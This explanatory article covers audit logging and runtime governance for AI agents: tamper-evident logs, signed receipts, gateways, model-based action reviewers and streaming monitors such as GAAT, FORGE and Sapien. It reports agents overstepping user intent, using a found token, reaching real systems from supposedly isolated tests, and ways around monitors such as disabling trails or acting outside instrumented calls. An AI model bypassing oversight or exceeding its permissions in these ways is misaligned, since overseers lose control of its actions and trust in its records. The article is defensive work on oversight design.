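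A record can also be incomplete. In an ordinary trail, CloudTrail omits a request's parameters if they exceed 100 kilobytes. A reviewer could then see that an agent made a very large request, but not everything it asked for.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Once the records exist, the company needs a way to tell whether somebody has changed them. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short value. The same data always gives the same value, and nobody can feasibly find different data that matches it. In a hash chain, each hash covers the current record and the hash before it:

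h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Suppose record 400 of 1,000 shows that server 37 was stopped, and somebody changes the server number to 73. This changes h(400) and every later hash, up to h(1,000). A reviewer who saved the original h(1,000) can recalculate the chain and find the mismatch.

The saved hash has to be somewhere the attacker can't reach. Otherwise, the attacker could edit record 400, recalculate the next 600 hashes and replace the saved copy. They could also remove the last ten records, and the shorter chain would still be valid.

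Checking one old record this way can require hashing every later record, which is slow in a log with a million entries. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. For four records:

```
a = H(record 1)   b = H(record 2)   c = H(record 3)   d = H(record 4)

left = H(a, b)    right = H(c, d)

root = H(left, right)
```

To prove that record 3 belongs to the log, the company gives the reviewer that record, d and left. The reviewer calculates c from the record, right from c and d, and the root from left and right. If the result matches a root that the reviewer already trusts, record 3 was in the log when the company calculated that root.

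Each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of n records needs about log₂(n) hashes. For a million records, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The reviewer doesn't need to see the other 999,999 records, so a company could prove to a customer that their record is in the log without disclosing anyone else's.

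AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains that CloudTrail hashes each log file and delivers an hourly digest file listing the hashes of that hour's files. Each digest also contains the hash and signature of the previous digest, forming a hash chain. AWS delivers a digest even after an hour without activity, so a reviewer can tell whether an hour had no activity or its records are missing.

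Trails created in the AWS console produce digests by default, while those created from the command line need an extra option. Nothing is checked until somebody runs the validation command, which AWS designed to start with the newest digest and work backwards, reporting any period it can't validate.

### Signatures, write-once storage and a separate account

AWS signs each digest with a private key that customers don't have. An attacker who controls the storage bucket could edit a log file and recalculate its hash, but couldn't sign a new digest to match. An outside reviewer can also use the signature to confirm that the digest came from AWS rather than the company under review.

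A signature doesn't prevent deletion, and AWS delivers the digests to the same bucket as the logs, so an attacker with enough access could delete both. The missing hours would be obvious, but the record of what happened during them would be lost.

Write-once storage prevents this. AWS's write-once feature, S3 Object Lock, keeps each stored version of a file for a set period. In governance mode, users with a special permission can still delete the file or change the lock. In compliance mode, nobody, including the account's root user, can delete or overwrite it before the period ends. Customers can extend the period but not shorten it. If a log file contains a customer's medical details by mistake, the company can't remove them early, so it should redact records before locking them.

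Closing the AWS account deletes the locked files, even in compliance mode. This is one reason to keep logs in a separate account that only the security team can use. Another is that an agent with full control of the account that holds the 100 servers would still have no permissions over the stored logs.

The agent could, however, stop new records from reaching the logging account by switching off the trail. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* describes a final digest that can cover events up to and including the request to stop logging. A reviewer could therefore see who switched off the trail, but the trail would contain no later events. The company can prevent the agent from switching it off by explicitly denying that action in the organization limits.

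These measures protect existing records, but they don't prove that every event produced one. If the agent has a login on server 38 and shuts the server down from inside the operating system, AWS receives no stop request, so CloudTrail has none to record. The log's hashes would still match, its signatures would still be valid and its files would still be locked.

If a company turns off validation on 2 January and turns it back on on 10 January, AWS never produces digests for the log files delivered in between. Somebody could edit those files without leaving a mismatch, and the gap can look harmless. A misconfigured bucket can also delay digests and make the chain look broken until AWS delivers them, so a reviewer who finds a break has to establish its cause before treating it as tampering.

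### Signed receipts and a log beside the rules

CloudTrail can't show which approval an action relied on, so some designs for agents record the decision itself. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes AgentBound, a framework that checks each action against three sets of rules before it runs. The first covers the permissions the owner delegated to the agent, and the second contains the owner's rules for how the agent should behave. The third comes from the service the agent is trying to use and describes, for example, whether the action is reversible. Each set produces a verdict to permit the action, send it for review or deny it, and AgentBound applies the strictest of the three.

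AgentBound records the result in a receipt:

receipt = (action, governance, judgments, outcome, signatures)

The governance field identifies the exact versions of the rules, including a hash of the owner's rules. In one example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign. Its permissions allow this, but the owner's rules require a review, so the receipt lists human approval as an unmet condition.

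The agent signs the receipt, and AgentBound then signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the verdict together. The agent can't alter the verdict without invalidating AgentBound's signature, and AgentBound can't attribute an invented request to the agent unless it has the agent's key. A reviewer can check both signatures, retrieve the rules used at the time and repeat the decision without relying on the agent or its software.

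This is more useful than an ordinary log when somebody disputes an approval. But AgentBound creates the receipt after evaluating the rules and before the action runs, so a reviewer also needs the CloudTrail record to prove that the server stopped. Repeating a decision also reproduces any false facts that went into it.

Kaul and colleagues assume that the signing keys are safe, that no action can bypass AgentBound and that every receipt reaches an append-only log, which accepts new records but no changes to old ones. They describe a benchmark but report no results yet. He and Yu did test whether reviewers could reconstruct decisions from their framework's records, but only in a simulation.

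*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent apply the rules itself. Before each important action, the agent reads the relevant rules, writes down whether the action complies, and then proceeds, changes its plan or asks a person. One server holds the rules, the log of the agent's reasoning and the interface that people use for oversight. Operators can read explanations, approve actions and change rules there without redeploying the agent.

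This arrangement also concentrates the risk, because an attacker who took control of the server could relax a rule, let the agent act and then remove the evidence. The log is meant to be append-only, but that restriction offers little protection if the attacker controls the software that enforces it. In discussing prompt injection, Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that the design has no dedicated layer against tampering. Sending a signed copy of each entry to a separate account would reduce this risk without changing the operators' interface.

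The design was tested on a supply chain system, with ten runs of each of four scenarios. The agent made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and all 40 explanations were complete. In the two failures, the agent found the correct rules and identified the conflict but still reached the wrong conclusion, so a complete explanation does not guarantee a correct decision.

AgentBound's receipts are a better basis for an audit than the agent's reasoning log because the component that makes the decision also signs it, and the receipts don't depend on the agent's account of its reasoning. The log could still help an engineer work out how an agent misread a rule. A company could keep both if reviewers treat the agent's explanations as unverified.

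### When a log write fails

Every design that records decisions needs a rule for when the log is unavailable. A fail-closed system refuses any action it can't record, while a fail-open system allows it. If the log store is down for 0.1% of the year, a fail-closed agent can't work for almost nine hours of that year. A fail-open agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would leave about 365 unrecorded over the year, and a one-hour outage would leave about 42 consecutive actions unrecorded.

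An attacker could exploit either rule by disabling the log. If the system fails open, this hides whatever the agent does next, and if it fails closed, every agent stops, including one that is trying to repair the damage.

CloudTrail doesn't make customers' requests wait for log delivery. If a storage bucket is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying to deliver the log files for 30 days, according to AWS's *View your log files*. This suits a provider whose customers can't stop work whenever a bucket is misconfigured, but a company may want a stricter rule for its own agents.

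Writing two records can make refusals less disruptive. The enforcement point records the approved action before sending the request, then adds the outcome afterwards. If it can't write the first record, it refuses the action. If only the second write fails, the log still shows that the agent had approval to stop server 37, and a reviewer can get the outcome from CloudTrail. Without the first record, the same failure could leave no evidence of the approval.

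When the log is unavailable, the best rule depends on the action. Stopping an idle server can wait, since a few hours' delay costs only the server's rent. Deletions and permission changes should also wait, because they may be hard to reverse and reviewers are likely to ask about them later. Restarting a failed payment server is more urgent, so the enforcement point could allow it and keep the record in a local queue until the log returns, as long as the agent can't edit that queue.

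### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems. These include systems for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices. Three articles set out the main logging duties:

| Article | Whom it covers | Duty |
|---|---|---|
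| 12 | Systems, and so the providers that develop them | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations that use the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Other EU or national law can change the retention period, and data protection law may limit what a company keeps. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law requires.

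Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, signatures or write-once storage. Bandara and colleagues argue that their reasoning log supports the Act's documentation and audit requirements. The log could help an auditor understand a decision, but it is weak evidence of compliance if an attacker can alter it.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under that timetable, none of the three duties applies yet in December 2026.

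The maintenance agent would probably fall outside these rules, because stopping idle servers for an ordinary company isn't one of the listed uses. The rules could apply if the agent were a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. CloudTrail's free 90-day history would then be too short, and it wouldn't include the agent's own decisions. Even keeping logs for six months may not be enough for a server like number 37, which the company needs only once a year.

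## How a streaming governance monitor detects and stops violations

CloudTrail's log files arrive about five minutes after an API call, which is soon enough for an audit but too late to stop an agent that is deleting servers. To intervene in time, a company has to check the agent's actions as they happen. It can put a gateway between the agent and its tools to hold each request until a policy engine has checked it. Or it can run a streaming governance monitor, which reads a record of each action while the agent keeps working.

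### Holding requests or reading events

Suppose the maintenance agent stops server 37 and then asks to stop server 38, breaking the rule of one server per task. A gateway would refuse the second request, but a monitor can respond only after AWS has accepted it, for example by cutting off the agent's access before it can stop server 39.

The damage a monitor allows depends on its own delay and the agent's pace. If the monitor takes d seconds to cut off an agent that completes a harmful action every g seconds, the number of harmful actions is about:

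1 + floor(d / g)

where "floor" means rounding down. If an agent takes nine seconds per deletion, a monitor that reacts in 0.127 seconds allows one deletion. If the agent acted every hundredth of a second, the same monitor would allow 13. No monitor of this kind can reduce the number to zero, so actions that nobody can undo should go through a gateway.

A gateway delays each request while checking it, and the company has to decide whether requests should go through or be blocked if the gateway fails. It also controls only the traffic that passes through it. Despite these drawbacks, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, rank checking before execution above checking afterwards. They treat checking afterwards as a fallback for when a company uses someone else's agent service and receives its logs but can't intercept its requests.

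AWS sells a gateway that intercepts traffic between agents and tools and evaluates each request before allowing or denying it, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). An administrator can also set a single policy to record its verdicts without enforcing them, according to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*. AWS then counts the requests for which that policy would have changed the decision.

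An administrator could try "one server per task" this way for two weeks. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule wouldn't have blocked anything in that period. If it reaches 40, the administrator can look at those requests and may find a weekly job that legitimately stops servers in pairs. A separate setting puts the whole policy engine in log-only mode, overriding the settings of individual policies. Someone who activates a policy but overlooks that setting will see verdicts in the log while the gateway blocks nothing.

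### Gateways with a model as the judge

It is hard to write a rule that determines whether "clean up old branches" gives an agent permission to delete branches on a shared server. Anthropic and OpenAI have each used a second AI model to make such judgments for their coding agents.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, which it treats as a measure of consent fatigue. In auto mode, a classifier judges the riskier actions instead, such as shell commands and calls to outside tools. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' outputs, so a persuasive agent or a planted instruction can't influence it directly. But it also can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a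 query result or made it up.

The classifier works in two stages: a fast check flags actions that look dangerous, and a slower one reasons about the flagged actions. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the full system also let through about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

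When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so everything it does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before the first agent receives the results. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the system stops the agent and asks a person. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that auto mode was the default in Claude Code by August 2026.

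OpenAI's reviewer judges fewer actions because its coding agent, Codex, works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the user's computer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

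On invented cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewer caught 90.3%. The sandbox blocks network access by default, so a request to a cloud provider would normally need review. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and they don't expect such systems to offer firm guarantees. An error rate of 10% or 17% is too high for a model to be the only protection for a production database, but a model can reasonably review requests that a narrow credential already limits.

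### What the stream has to carry and remember

A monitor that works alongside the agent needs events with enough detail to judge. Pathak and Jain (2026), in *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, present a design called GAAT and a prototype that watches five agents processing orders for an online shop. Each event has six parts:

e = (τ, a_s, a_r, op, ctx, gov)

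| Part | Meaning | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Time | 18:01:12 UTC |
| a_s | Agent that sends | ShippingAgent |
| a_r | Agent that receives | AnalyticsAgent |
| op | Operation | Pass on customer records |
| ctx | Working context | Order number and destination |
| gov | Facts for the rules | Personal data from the EU, high sensitivity, now going to the US, signature verified |

The last part also contains the lineage, the path the data has taken through earlier agents. CloudTrail's record of an API call has no field for any of this, so the company's own software has to produce these events.

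A durable queue then stores the events until the monitor reads them. GAAT uses Apache Kafka, which keeps copies of each event on several machines in case one crashes. Many Kafka systems guarantee "at least once" delivery. AxonOps' *At-Least-Once Delivery* explains that the sender waits for an acknowledgement and resends the event if none arrives, so an event may appear twice. If the monitor counted both copies, one stopped server would look like two. Each event therefore needs an identifier so the monitor can ignore repeats.

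Confluent's *Kafka Message Delivery Guarantees* also describes an "exactly once" mode. That guarantee doesn't automatically cover actions outside Kafka, such as paging an engineer or revoking a token. Making those actions safe to repeat prevents harm from duplicates.

Kafka divides a stream into partitions so that several machines can read it at once, and it preserves order only within a partition. If a company groups events by agent, each agent's actions stay in order, but a task that passes through three agents may span three partitions. The monitor could then receive the last handover before the first. Grouping events by task avoids this, although one very busy task can then slow its partition.

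Events can also arrive late. Suppose the rule forbids two server stops within ten minutes for one task. The agent stops one server at 18:01 and another at 18:09, but a network fault delays the second event until 18:14. A monitor that uses arrival times would miss the violation, because the events arrive 13 minutes apart even though the stops happened eight minutes apart. Apache Flink's *Streaming Analytics*, the guide to a widely used stream processor, recommends using the time of the event itself when results must be reproducible.

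The monitor still has to decide how long to wait for delayed events. In Apache Flink, a watermark is a marker in the stream indicating that all events up to a given time should have arrived, and any older event that appears afterwards counts as late. The monitor needs a watermark for a rule about something missing, such as "no approval arrived within five minutes", because the approval may just be delayed. It can raise an alarm about two stops as soon as it has received both, without waiting for a watermark.

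Finally, the monitor has to keep track of what happened earlier. Storing a task's whole history and rereading it for each event would be slow, so Kaptein and colleagues propose a short summary that the monitor updates at every step. It could contain the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, the number of steps so far and whether a person has approved anything. The summary has to survive a restart, because if the monitor restarts after the first stop and its count returns to zero, it will treat server 38 as the task's first.

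### One event through GAAT

Suppose ShippingAgent passes customer records to AnalyticsAgent. GAAT builds on OpenTelemetry, which records each operation as a span with start and end times. When the operation ends, GAAT labels the span with the data's type, sensitivity and location, and adds the chain of agents that handled the data. It then signs the event with the agent's private key and sends it to a three-server Kafka cluster.

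GAAT next verifies the signature and checks whether it has received the event before. The second check is needed because an attacker could record a valid event and send it again later with a signature that still matches. To detect repeats, GAAT uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that can recognise earlier events without storing them in full. The filter sometimes mistakes a new event for an old one, at a designed rate of one in 10,000. Its window is ten minutes, so it may not recognise a copy sent an hour later.

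GAAT then enriches the event with the history the rules need and looks for signs that other events are missing. Open Policy Agent applies 25 rules to the enriched event. Each rule returns a verdict (allow, flag, quarantine or deny) and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the verdicts differ, the most severe one applies, so adding a rule can never weaken the outcome and the order of evaluation doesn't matter.

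GAAT combines confidence scores by taking the highest, which is a mistake. Suppose one rule returns "deny" with a confidence of 0.5, and another returns "allow" with 0.99. The combined result is "deny" with 0.99, although the only rule that found a violation did so with a confidence no better than chance. Operators will therefore trust the verdict too much. GAAT should use only the confidence scores of rules that returned the winning verdict.

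The enforcement component then responds at one of five levels:

| Level | Response |
|---|---|
| 0 | Allow |
| 1 | Alert |
| 2 | Flag |
| 3 | Redirect |
| 4 | Quarantine |

Quarantine removes the agent from its Kafka group, invalidates its tool tokens and blocks its network connections. Revoked tokens can keep working for a while, as they do on AWS, so the network block is a useful second barrier. GAAT also updates the agent's trust level and permitted capabilities, and records events in a Merkle tree.

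### Personal data that passes through three agents

Pathak and Jain use an example in which no single handover looks wrong. OrderAgent sends an EU customer's personal data to ShippingAgent. A check on that handover passes because nobody has yet chosen a destination outside the EU. ShippingAgent then forwards the data to AnalyticsAgent, which runs in a US region. A check of this second handover alone also passes, because nothing in it shows that the data came from the EU.

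GAAT's event for the second handover includes the origin and the whole chain. A rule for Open Policy Agent could therefore read:

```
package residency
import rego.v1

eu_regions := {"eu-west-1", "eu-west-3", "eu-central-1"}

deny if {
    input.gov.classification == "personal"
    input.gov.origin == "EU"
    not input.receiver.region in eu_regions
}
```

The rule denies the transfer if the data is personal and came from the EU, and the receiver is outside the listed regions. It only has to check one event because the lineage already includes the facts from earlier events.

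The rule depends on that lineage. If ShippingAgent's software drops the origin field, the second condition can't be true, so the rule doesn't deny anything. A safer version would also deny transfers of personal data of unknown origin, but it would block some legitimate transfers. If ShippingAgent summarises the records in its own words before passing them on, the software has to label the summary as derived from EU data, even though none of the original text remains.

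### Rules about a whole path of actions

Lineage tracks a piece of data, but other rules depend on everything an agent has done, such as whether it read customer records before emailing a stranger. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the defences supplied with agents mostly check one call or prompt at a time, and that rules about several steps need a record of the agent's earlier actions.

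Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, P is its path so far, s\* is the action it proposes and Σ is a record that all the company's agents share. The result is the probability that the action breaks the policy. Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. The shared record matters when, for example, one agent advises on a confidential merger and another trades shares. The first can pass the second information that it must not have, even while each stays within its own permissions.

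When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine them like this:

risk = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined risk of about 0.65, which might block an action even though each score is low. The formula assumes that the policies fail independently. If all ten respond to the same fact, the true risk could be as low as 0.1. Kaptein and colleagues recognise that large sets of policies can block too much, and they advise testing new policies without enforcement first. They report no experiments, and their example product comes from Kyvvu, where two of them work. The product's scores reflect severity because nobody yet has the data to turn them into real probabilities.

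One of the sample policies requires a human approval at some point in the path before any external action. A single approval early in the task would therefore satisfy the policy for every email the agent sends afterward. A better rule would tie each approval to one action, just as credentials issued for one approved change cover only that change.

A path rule can also be an exact pattern. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google that writes a new policy for each task, using a notation based on regular expressions. For the maintenance agent, a policy could be:

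```
list_servers@found . stop_server(id=PREDICATE(idle_in_found))
```

The dot means "then", and "@found" saves the list that the first call returns. The agent may stop a server only after fetching the list, and only if the list shows that server as idle. The pattern contains only one stop, so Sapien blocks a second. A false entry in the list could still cause the agent to stop the wrong server.

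Sapien uses a language model to write the policy before the agent starts. That model reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so text planted in an email can't influence it. Tiffany and colleagues asked whether an attacker in full control of the agent could succeed within the policy. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. In Toolathlon, a set of longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as a plain list of allowed tools did. Agents under Sapien completed nearly as many tasks as unrestricted ones.

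Some rules require an agent to take a later step, such as "if the agent stops a server, it must confirm within ten minutes that no service has failed". *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that rules without operators for time can require an earlier step but not a later one. If the agent never confirms, a gateway has no request to refuse, so this kind of rule needs a monitor with a timer. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one rule language for both live enforcement and checks on finished runs, which would let a company test such a rule on old logs before applying it to working agents.

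### How GAAT escalates its response

GAAT's response becomes stronger as an agent's violations accumulate:

level = min(4, base + floor(violations / k))

The base depends on the kind of violation. The count covers a fixed period of recent history and includes every event that received a verdict other than "allow". The company chooses k, the number of violations that raises the level by one. With a base of 1 and k = 2, the levels are:

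| Violations in the period | Calculation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Alert |
| 2 or 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Flag |
| 4 or 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 | Redirect |
| 6 or more | 1 + 3 = 4 | Quarantine |

An agent reaches level 3 after five violations and level 4, which is quarantine, after six. Without a check for duplicates, an agent with only three violations would be quarantined if Kafka delivered each one twice.

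Gradual escalation suits mistakes that do little harm. When Pathak and Jain replaced the escalation levels with a choice between allowing and denying, the false positive rate rose from 1.1% to 8.9% because borderline cases were now denied. But a base of 1 would produce only an alert for deleting a database, so violations of that kind need a base of 4.

GAAT also has a circuit breaker, meant to catch an agent that breaks rules in rapid succession. It quarantines an agent at once if the agent commits more than 3k violations within a quarter of the usual period. But the ordinary formula reaches level 4 after (4 − base) × k violations. With a base of 1, that is 3k violations, one fewer than the breaker needs, and a higher base lowers the number further. Because the breaker counts over a shorter period, its count can never exceed the formula's.

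The breaker can act before the formula reaches level 4 only if the base is 0. With k = 2, the breaker would fire at the seventh violation and the formula would reach level 4 at the eighth. Since level 0 means "allow", a base of 0 applies to a violation that GAAT at first lets pass.

Only a human operator can reset the breaker, which may explain why it raised the share of runs that settled at a fixed level from 97.37% to 99.91% in Pathak and Jain's simulations. Outside a simulation, an agent with a base of 1 would already be in quarantine after six violations and would rarely commit a seventh. A company that wants a person to approve every release from quarantine should attach that requirement to level 4 itself.

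### The bound on false quarantines

A monitor that can cut off an agent can also cut off the wrong one. Pathak and Jain give a limit for the probability of a false quarantine:

P(false quarantine) ≤ ε + (1 − ε)δ

Here ε is the probability that noise corrupts an event, and δ is the probability that the rules wrongly flag an uncorrupted one as a violation. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.011, the limit is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.011, or about 3.08%.

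The formula assumes that noise affects each event independently. The false quarantine rate stayed within the limit in 84.38% of 10,000 simulations. Pathak and Jain attribute the failures in the other simulations to correlated noise, so they multiply the limit by 1 + ρ, where ρ measures the correlation. For ρ = 0.2, the new limit is about 3.7%. It held in 96.1% of the simulations with correlated noise, so it is a useful estimate but not a guarantee.

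In practice, wrong events are likely to be correlated. If an update to the labelling software starts marking US addresses as European, it will produce hundreds of wrong events together, and several agents could be quarantined within minutes. An operator who knew only the long-run average of 3% would have little reason to expect this.

The limit also applies to each decision separately, but wrong verdicts add up in the escalation formula. GAAT wrongly acted on 0.9% of legitimate operations in its main test. At that rate, an agent would collect six false violations on average from about 670 legitimate operations within the counting period, enough for quarantine when the base is 1 and k is 2. An agent that carries out more operations therefore needs a higher k, or a rule based on the proportion of its actions that are violations.

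### GAAT against four other systems

Pathak and Jain ran GAAT and four other systems on the same simulated workload. A central gateway judged each call before it went through. Per-agent guardrails, modelled on NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checked each agent's inputs and outputs. Cedar applied ordinary authorization rules. A dashboard displayed events for people to read but enforced nothing automatically.

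| System | Violations prevented | Legitimate operations wrongly acted on | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAAT | 98.3% | 0.9% | 8.4 ms to detect, 127 ms to enforce |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | 1.8% | 340 ms |
| Per-agent guardrails | 78.8% | 4.2% | 45 ms |
| Cedar | 76.8% | 2.5% | 112 ms |
| Dashboard | 27.1% | 0.0% | 15.2 seconds |

Pathak and Jain's table compares the gateway's 340 milliseconds with GAAT's 8.4, but elsewhere they describe the 340 as the time to enforce a decision. The comparable figure for GAAT is 127 milliseconds, which makes GAAT about 2.7 times as fast as the gateway, rather than 40 times.

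Only 250 of the test's 5,000 operations were violations, 25 in each of ten runs. A rate of 98.3% would mean that GAAT prevented 245.75 violations, which isn't a whole number, so the rate may be an average from the resampling that Pathak and Jain used to estimate their margin of error. If GAAT prevented 246, a standard 95% interval would run from about 96.0% to 99.4%, somewhat wider than the 97.1% to 99.2% they report. GAAT would still be clearly ahead of the gateway, by about 22 violations.

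It is less clear why GAAT did better. None of the other systems had its lineage data, so none could recognise EU data at the second handover. Pathak and Jain acknowledge this and treat lineage as part of what they are testing. They also used the guardrails' default settings and wrote no rules for them that span several agents. When they removed the added history from GAAT, 12.4% of violations escaped, slightly more than the central gateway's 10.6%. The two figures may come from different data, but they suggest that most of GAAT's advantage came from better information. A gateway with the same lineage data might have done as well.

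### The 99.7% figure and the timing problem

Pathak and Jain also report that GAAT prevented 99.7% of violations in 12,000 traces, collected over 48 hours without any planted violations. They consider this figure the most representative of real use. GAAT failed to prevent about 37 violations, a number equal to 0.3% of the 12,000 traces, so they appear to have divided by all the traces, including those without violations.

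The prevention rate should be the share of violations that GAAT prevented, but Pathak and Jain don't say how many violations there were. If 5% of the traces contained a violation, as in the planted test, there were 600 and GAAT prevented 93.8% of them. If only 1% did, there were 120 and it prevented 69%.

The same problem affects another test, which varied the share of violations. GAAT reportedly prevented 99.92% of them when one operation in 1,000 was a violation. But ten runs of 1,000 operations would contain about ten violations, and no whole number out of ten gives 99.92%. The 98.3% in the main comparison can't have the same explanation, because the dashboard would then have let through more violations than there were. The 98.3% remains the better figure, despite the small sample.

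Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented only if GAAT blocked it before the operation finished. But they measure both latencies from the end of the span, when the recorded operation is already over, so enforcement that arrives 127 milliseconds later can't have stopped that operation.

Both definitions could hold if the span covers only part of the operation. For example, a span might end when ShippingAgent has prepared a transfer, and GAAT might then block the transfer before any data leaves. Or the "operation" might be a whole order, and GAAT might stop a later step after an earlier one has broken the rule. For personal data, this difference determines whether the records reached the US. Pathak and Jain also don't explain how the dashboard prevented 27.1% of violations when it had no automatic enforcement and took 15.2 seconds to detect a violation.

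### Combining a blocking check with the stream

A gateway can use the history in a stream without giving up its ability to refuse a request. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built such a system, called FORGE. One part records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with a link from each event to the later events it may have influenced. The other part holds each proposed action, waits until the graph includes everything that led to it, and then applies the rules. One rule blocks leaks:

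```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

FORGE denies an action that would send something outside the company if an untrusted source may have influenced the action and it may contain sensitive data. The labels for untrusted influence and sensitive data both pass along the graph's links, including those between agents. In the earlier example, a label for EU data would follow the customer's records from OrderAgent to AnalyticsAgent, and FORGE could block the transfer before it happened.

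Palumbo and colleagues used AgentDojo to compare agents that received a reminder of the user's request with agents that also worked under FORGE. With FORGE, the attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. FORGE treats everything in a model's history as a possible influence on its next message, so one untrusted document can taint all the agent's later work. A company would have to decide which actions justify the drop in completed tasks.

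Checking an agent's actions need not be slow. In a test with customer service agents, FORGE's median check took less than a millisecond, although blocked actions sometimes led to extra model calls that took much longer. This result isn't directly comparable with GAAT's, because GAAT ran on different equipment and did more work per event, such as verifying signatures.

*AAGATE* (Huang, Lambros and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches differently. All external calls go through one gateway, a second agent examines planned actions before they run, and another component can cut an agent off when the monitoring signals an emergency. Kafka sits between the agents and the gateway and carries the requests themselves as well as records of them, so a repeated event could cause damage. If Kafka delivered two copies of a request to create a server, the gateway would have to recognise the second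 as a duplicate, or the company would pay for two servers.

For the maintenance agent, a company could send deletions and permission changes through a blocking check and let the monitor read the rest, including stops, which are easy to reverse.

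## What the monitor cannot see

Blocking checks and monitors can evaluate only the data they receive, and only against written rules. GAAT's 98.3% prevention rate comes from a test in which Pathak and Jain planted known kinds of violation in operations their software was set up to record. In real use, agents can also do harm outside the recorded operations or in ways no rule describes.

### Calls that leave no event

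GAAT's events come from software built into each agent. If the maintenance agent runs a command directly on its machine, or uses a token it finds in a file as the PocketOS agent did, the request can reach the cloud without producing an event. People watching the monitor cannot distinguish this from a period of no activity.

Companies may learn of such calls late or from someone else. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs, which found three cases of models reaching real systems. Two of the affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed. In a separate test of an OpenAI model, run with an outside firm, the supposedly isolated environment could reach the public internet. These were security tests, so they do not show how often this happens with ordinary business agents, but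 they show that a team can be wrong about where its agents' traffic goes.

The company can find some of these calls by comparing its governance events with CloudTrail. If a stop in CloudTrail has no matching governance event, either the request bypassed the monitor or its event was lost in transit. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a commentary by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on logs of this kind because the receiving system writes them, rather than the agent. The comparison runs minutes late, though, and covers file reads only if the company pays for that logging.

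A network rule can prevent more, because it lets the agent's machine connect only to approved addresses, through a monitored gateway. Somebody then has to update the list whenever the agent needs a new service. A canary, which is a decoy such as a credential that no task needs, takes less work to maintain. Any use of it raises an alarm, but it detects only an agent that touches it.

### Missing, forged and repeated events

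An instrumented call can still lose its event if a program crashes or the network fails. Pathak and Jain first looked for missing events by counting how many each agent sent, and detected 71% of the omissions. Agents often send events in bursts, so a low count may be normal.

Pathak and Jain then used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of a process whose stages an observer can't see directly. OrderAgent, for example, starts an order, validates it, chooses a route and confirms. The monitor receives only events, but each stage tends to produce certain events and lead to certain other stages. They estimated the probabilities of these events and transitions from 8,000 normal traces containing about 40,000 events, collected over 12 hours. While the agents work, GAAT calculates how probable each sequence of events is under the model and raises an alert if the probability is too low. If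 an order goes straight from "validated" to "confirmed", which almost never happened in training, an event is probably missing.

This method detected 92.3% of omissions. Pathak and Jain attribute the other 7.7% mainly to retries and fallbacks that were legitimate but absent from the training data. Suppose a courier's service fails and OrderAgent chooses a second route. The full sequence now contains two routing events, a pattern the model was not trained on, so it may raise a false alarm. If one of those events goes missing, the remaining sequence looks exactly like an ordinary order, and GAAT misses the omission.

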